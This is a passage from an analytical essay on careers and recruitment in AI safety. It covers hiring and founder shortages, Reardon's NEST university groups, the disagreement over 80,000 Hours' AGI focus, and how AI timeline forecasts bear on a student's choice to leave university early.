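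Employers may also be looking in too few places. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers of EA groups. When a reader questioned this, she answered that such people exist but are hard to find, since they don't share a job title or a professional network. Another commenter still found her claim astounding, and pointed to the environmental, labour and social justice movements, which have decades of experience organising people. Even if these people are hard to find, a field with this much money could pay someone to look for them.

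Austin Chen, in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety*, agrees that most organisations' biggest problem is hiring good people, and expects more funding to make the problem worse. His first proposal is a service that interviews a candidate once and sends the results to many employers, as the company Triplebyte did for programmers. This would help if employers are overlooking good candidates among their applications, but Reardon thinks there are too few good candidates, in which case it would do little.

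### Founders

New organisations have created most of the recent jobs. In McAleese's tables, organisations and teams that started in 2023 or later account for 438 of the roughly 700 people the field added after 2022. A shortage of founders would therefore make it harder for other people to find jobs in the field.

Żurek suspects that founders are scarce, but she found only anecdotes and no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and McAleese's tables have about 25 entries dated 2024. She also sees why able people might avoid founding one. In most professions the person in charge gets more money and status than the specialists, but in AI safety a founder takes on much more risk and responsibility than a researcher for little extra reward. Incubators and funders also want evidence of credibility, which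 people usually earn through research, so someone who is good at running organisations but not at research may never become a founder.

Governments have started some of the largest new employers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office account for 125 of the 438 jobs, and neither depended on an exceptional founder persuading a grantmaker to fund it.

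## How should AI timelines shape careers and recruitment?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as outperforming experts at nearly all tasks. Shorter timelines leave people less time to train before the work matters most. Reardon's advice to ambitious people and his approach to recruitment both take years to produce results, but he explains them without giving a date for AGI.

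### Levelling up

In his 2024 farewell episode for 80,000 Hours, Reardon said he was joining LawAI out of "some kind of urgency about levelling up". He wanted to take on a bigger challenge and do it well enough that people would notice and trust him with larger projects. His most common advice to others was similar.

Reardon started from the premise that few people were worried about AI. He argued that society won't let a small group have much influence until the group has done impressive things that officials, funders and possible collaborators can recognise. He hoped the group would become credible enough that bills like SB 1047 weren't vetoed.

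He thought this also settled the choice between direct work and earning to give, in favor of direct work, for really ambitious people. If a project is good enough, people with far more money than its founder could ever earn will notice and fund it. His example was GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Its work so impressed one pair of billionaires that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of it. He thought GiveWell's founders would have achieved only a small fraction as much if they had stayed in finance and donated. Reardon calls this story "maybe-naïve" in *12 Theses on EA*. It is also a single success, and nobody has counted the excellent projects that no billionaire noticed.

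Reardon said there was "quite a high bar" for this advice, and he wasn't sure he cleared it himself. His record so far was mixed, and he took that as a reason to try for the larger prize, knowing he might later wish he had stayed where he was. When his colleague Arden Koehler asked whether everyone should always be trying to level up, he said no, and that people should look for the place where they are most useful, given what everyone else is doing.

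Koehler also worried that people in EA change jobs often, and that each time an organisation has to recruit and train someone new. Reardon agreed, and added that people who leave take knowledge with them that nobody can write down. But he didn't want employees or employers to hold back. He wanted 80,000 Hours and organisations like it to find new people, so that good organisations could stop taking staff from one another.

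His own experience also shaped his advice on career capital, the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that raise a person's later impact. He felt that he had stopped building it at 80,000 Hours, mostly because he had let a disagreement with his manager about the advising service sour the work. He advised new employees to put their own ideas aside for a year to 18 months and make their manager's plan succeed. The manager will then vouch for them, and people will listen when they disagree. He warned, though, that someone who acts on another person's vision every day may end up believing in it.

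Eighteen months is very little in a 40-year career, but it is half the time between now and the end of 2029. Someone who started a job in January 2027 and followed this advice would begin pushing their own ideas in mid-2028. If AI transforms the field before then, they will have had little chance to use the trust they earned.

### Recruiting fans

In the third of his *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon compares EA to professional sport, where fans want their team to win and rarely ask what they will personally get out of it. He thinks EA organisations make a mistake when they present themselves as recruiting players, who will work on the problems directly, when they could be recruiting fans, by which he mainly means donors. "If you focus on recruiting fans, the players recruit themselves!" he writes. Those who never become players are still fans, whereas people who came for a job and didn't get one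 tend to be disgruntled.

In his tenth thesis, Reardon recalls that when he first encountered EA, people talked mostly about earning money and where to donate it. They felt like supporters of the charities and weren't competing with each other for jobs. He believes this produced a deep pool of talent, from which many leaders later came. Allowing for the movement's growth, he thinks it is "doing worse on talent now that we're so single-mindedly focused on it". He argues that a supporter will readily take a job in the movement, but that it is harder to turn a job seeker into both a supporter and an outstanding worker. Recruiters who approach outstanding people directly, he says, seem desperate to them and promise too much to everyone else.

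He doesn't offer a measure of talent for either period, and a fair comparison would be difficult. The supporters he remembers from 2015 have had more than ten years to become leaders, while someone who joined in 2024 has had two. The early supporters who became leaders are also easier to remember. One commenter had the impression that few early donors now give to organisations their peers founded. If that is right, the early supporters didn't particularly support the leaders who came from among them.

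The sporting comparison is also flawed, because football clubs usually find players by sending scouts to watch children play, not by recruiting fans. They then train the best children for years, which looks more like a fellowship programme than a supporters' club. Reardon is more convincing about the people who don't get jobs. A movement that attracts 100 people and employs five of them should care what the other 95 do next, and a fan club gives them a reason to stay.

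But fans were more obviously useful when EA was short of money. Large funders now have more money for AI safety than they can easily spend, so another small donor adds less than in 2015. Reardon himself told ambitious people in 2024 that donating was a weaker choice than direct work. He could say that he was advising exceptional people then and is now thinking about everyone else. But in 2024 he also wanted 80,000 Hours to go out and create an abundance of talent, and by late 2025 he thought looking for talent so directly was part of the problem.

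### NEST's method

NEST acts on the preference for fans by supporting ideas-first groups, which centre on discussion, instead of careers-first groups, which try to move members into particular jobs. In *Building Ideas-First EA*, Reardon says that thinking about the ideas will lead some people to high-impact work, but that NEST is "not optimizing for this". It wants good conversations, members who understand about 200 concepts from subjects such as economics and game theory, and friends who will help each other act on their beliefs.

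His reason in *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* is that "we're still fundamentally bottlenecked on good ideas". He argues that helping clever people form their own picture of the world might produce new ideas, whereas filling jobs doesn't. He also thinks a movement has to pass on the motives that started it. If its members talk only like technical experts, newcomers will learn the conclusions without the concern for others that led to them, and the concern will disappear when the founders retire or burn out.

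Most of the work happens in one-to-one or small-group conversations, which talks and reading groups mainly serve to set up. A newcomer comes to an easy event, perhaps a stall where each push-up earns 20 cents for a charity of their choice, and signs up for a one-to-one meeting. The organiser first tries to understand which problems the newcomer thinks are important and why, then suggests one or two readings, perhaps including a serious challenge to whatever the newcomer finds most exciting. Both should be willing to change their minds, and the organiser should reward careful thinking whatever conclusion it leads to.

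Reardon chose universities because students are still deciding what to believe and are unusually likely to act on what they decide. He doesn't expect many to be interested, and would call engaging 2% of all students a wild success. He thinks a typical campus has at least 20 people who already sympathise with EA and three to ten times as many who like big questions. NEST plans to concentrate on seven universities, with coaching, workshops, grants of up to $20,000 and some full-time organisers. Posting on the Forum as Mjreard, he explained that European universities were too far away, physically and culturally, for such close support.

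At that size, NEST can't compete with fellowships on numbers. If each of seven groups engages 100 students and one in 20 goes into AI safety, that makes 35 people, compared with the 2,000 or more fellows Żurek expects in 2026. NEST would need to produce a few people who do something that fellows don't, such as founding an organisation or noticing a neglected problem. Its method could plausibly help with that, but good evidence would take years to collect, and the quality of a conversation is hard to measure in the meantime.

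The premise about ideas is also open to doubt. Employers mostly complain about a lack of senior staff, and an organisation with 30 good projects and nobody to run them doesn't need another. Reardon may be thinking of larger questions, such as which problems the field should work on. Employers don't advertise for answers to those, so they wouldn't report a shortage.

### The dispute over 80,000 Hours

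In March 2025, Reardon's old employer, 80,000 Hours (2025), moved in nearly the opposite direction, announcing that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. AI had been at the top of its list of problems since 2016, but now it thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It thought people had a short time to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled, and it didn't have enough researchers and writers to cover AI properly along with everything else.

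80,000 Hours kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, but set a higher bar for them. It would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, though it still included subjects such as biosecurity where they affected how AGI would go. Reardon's old advising team changed less than some others because it already prioritized people interested in AI. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and admitted that it would leave other causes more neglected.

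Reardon criticised the decision in his essay *Sadly, 80k*. In the ninth of his *12 Theses on EA*, he planned to revisit the essay to draw out the main points of disagreement, without the parts about a video and his personal story. He wants 80,000 Hours to keep covering a range of causes and to say how it resolves the hardest questions, but to assume that readers are at least as capable of answering them.

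He had a related complaint about the organisation's film on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to the video team's own review, he mostly objected that the film didn't make an argument, though he thought the next one was better. The film cost about $160,000, including staff time, and had 8.9 million views by December 2025. But the team didn't know whether it had changed what anyone did, so these figures don't show whether a story without an argument is a good way to recruit people.

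Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, replied that nobody can aim at "the good" without choosing a more immediate goal, and that the organisation had only replaced one such goal, better careers in general, with another. She said staff still debated which AI problems to prioritise, including AI-assisted coups and the welfare of digital minds. Reardon answered that the question was whether to show people the reasoning or the conclusion first. He doubted that even Koehler could do both, and asked who would still teach the reasoning if 80,000 Hours stopped.

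They agree on more than this suggests. Koehler also worries that people will take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helps, and she accepts that teaching them to ask will make the website more complicated and lose some readers. They disagree mostly about whether an organisation that has announced its answer can still teach people to question it. A reader who knows that the adviser wants everyone to work in AI may well stop raising doubts.

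Some commenters on the announcement wanted both. One, Rocky, asked 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name and preserve the broader service, which had taken thirteen years to build and which smaller projects couldn't quickly replace. A staff member answered that a second website was possible, but that the organisation still had to choose how to use its existing staff and reputation. The staff member also conceded that a narrower focus might lose part of the traditional audience and could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI.

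Forecasts since then have moved in 80,000 Hours' favour, but that answers only the critics who expected AGI later. The announcement distinguished these critics from people who preferred to cover many causes whatever they believed about AI, and Reardon is mainly in the second group. He doesn't say the focus is mistaken for everyone. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, he writes of the EA community's increasingly exclusive attention to AI that "it may be right to do this", and presents NEST as filling the gap this leaves.

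### Planning for more than one timeline

In a May 2026 interview about his new careers book, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described three timelines for AI that outperforms people at most tasks (Qureshi, 2026). In the shortest, it arrives by 2029; in the longest, progress levels off for decades; the third falls in between. Todd doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest. A senior government official can affect AI policy now but may have much less influence after leaving office. A new graduate has little influence now but could have a lot in ten years, and so gives up less by preparing for a later date.

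Todd still took the short timeline seriously. Forecasters he trusted had told him in February that AI had about a 10% chance of starting to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd thought each company might then have the equivalent of ten million researchers and make five years' progress in one.

By November, the forecasts had become even shorter. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Many students now joining university groups will still be students then.

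Todd recommends that people who want to move quickly spend a few months preparing. They would read 11 essential pieces, take an introductory course, choose a kind of work that suits them and ask people at the organisations they like what would make them the best candidate. Then they would apply widely and complete a project to show employers. He says it is very possible to get into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. That seems realistic for an experienced accountant or press officer, but much less so for a 20-year-old, because few jobs are open to beginners.

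Todd also says people can help without changing jobs by donating, explaining the problem to others and building political support for a pause if one becomes necessary. A fan can do all three, so Reardon's approach may be faster than it looks. Someone who joins a group this autumn can write to a politician next month. Donating is perhaps the least useful of the three. Todd's example was METR, which evaluates AI models and had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so more money helps it only if it can find the staff.

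NEST's allies are in a hurry too. In *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, a summer 2026 call for organisers on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that "the AGI clock is ticking" and that the movement wanted to build capacity as fast as it could. NEST sponsored the project, whose meetups were meant to be fun and undemanding, with a recruitment pitch of at most five minutes. Astral Codex Ten listed 79 meetups in 15 countries by about the start of September. So groups can multiply in a few months, although students still need years to finish a degree.

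### A student who starts in 2026

A second-year student who goes to one of these meetups and joins the group might graduate in the middle of 2029, ready to work on AI safety. Alternatively, the student could leave university at the end of 2026 for a junior job in the field. The following calculation compares these two paths as an illustration, and is not an argument Reardon makes.

One unit is a year of the early leaver's work. In the short case, human work on AI safety stops making a difference at the end of 2028, when the leaver has contributed two units and the graduate none. In the long case, that happens at the end of 2039. The leaver contributes 13 units, and the graduate works for ten and a half years but gets more done per year.

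| Graduate's output per year | Graduate's total in the long case | Leaver's total in the long case | Leaving early is better if the chance of the short case is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 units | 13.1 | 13 | 6% |
| 1.5 units | 15.8 | 13 | 58% |
| 2 units | 21 | 13 | 80% |

In the middle row, leaving early gains two units in the short case and loses 2.75 in the long one, so the two choices have equal expected value if the short case has a 58% chance. That probability is within the AI Futures Project's range, but the project was forecasting something else. People may still have useful work after AI can beat experts, especially in government and in overseeing AI systems, and a slowdown would give them more time to do it.

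The answer depends heavily on how much the student gains by staying. A 100% advantage that lasts a decade is hard to believe, since a student who left would be learning on the job. Work in the last years before a transformation might also be worth more than work at other times. If each year in the short case is worth three times as much, the 58% in the middle row falls to 31%.

But most second-year students don't really have this choice, because nobody has offered them a job. Suppose the student can apply without leaving university and has a one in ten chance of success. The percentages in the table stay the same, but in the short case the expected loss from not applying shrinks from two years of junior work to about ten weeks. A student with an offer has a much harder decision than one who is only wondering whether to drop out and look.

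The organiser may have more to lose than the student. The full-time organisers Reardon wants could probably do useful AI safety work now. If they spend 2027 and 2028 preparing students for jobs in 2029 and the short case comes true, the field loses two years of work from people it could have employed. The students' contributions as fans would have to make up for that loss.

If timelines are long, the group could be very valuable. Its members would have learned to compare problems before committing to one, which should help when the field's priorities change. By the mid-2030s, some of them could be the managers and founders who are now so hard to find. NEST would also count those who chose global health or biosecurity as successes, although a recruiter for AI safety would not.

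The student can also stay at university and spend the summers of 2027 and 2028 in fellowships or on projects of the kind Todd recommends. NEST's approach allows for this, since Reardon accepts that the honest advice for some people may be to take a job or join a programme. But students can only weigh that advice if they know how soon AI might change their plans. An organiser who tells a newcomer about 200 useful concepts should also mention the forecasts for 2027 in the first few conversations.
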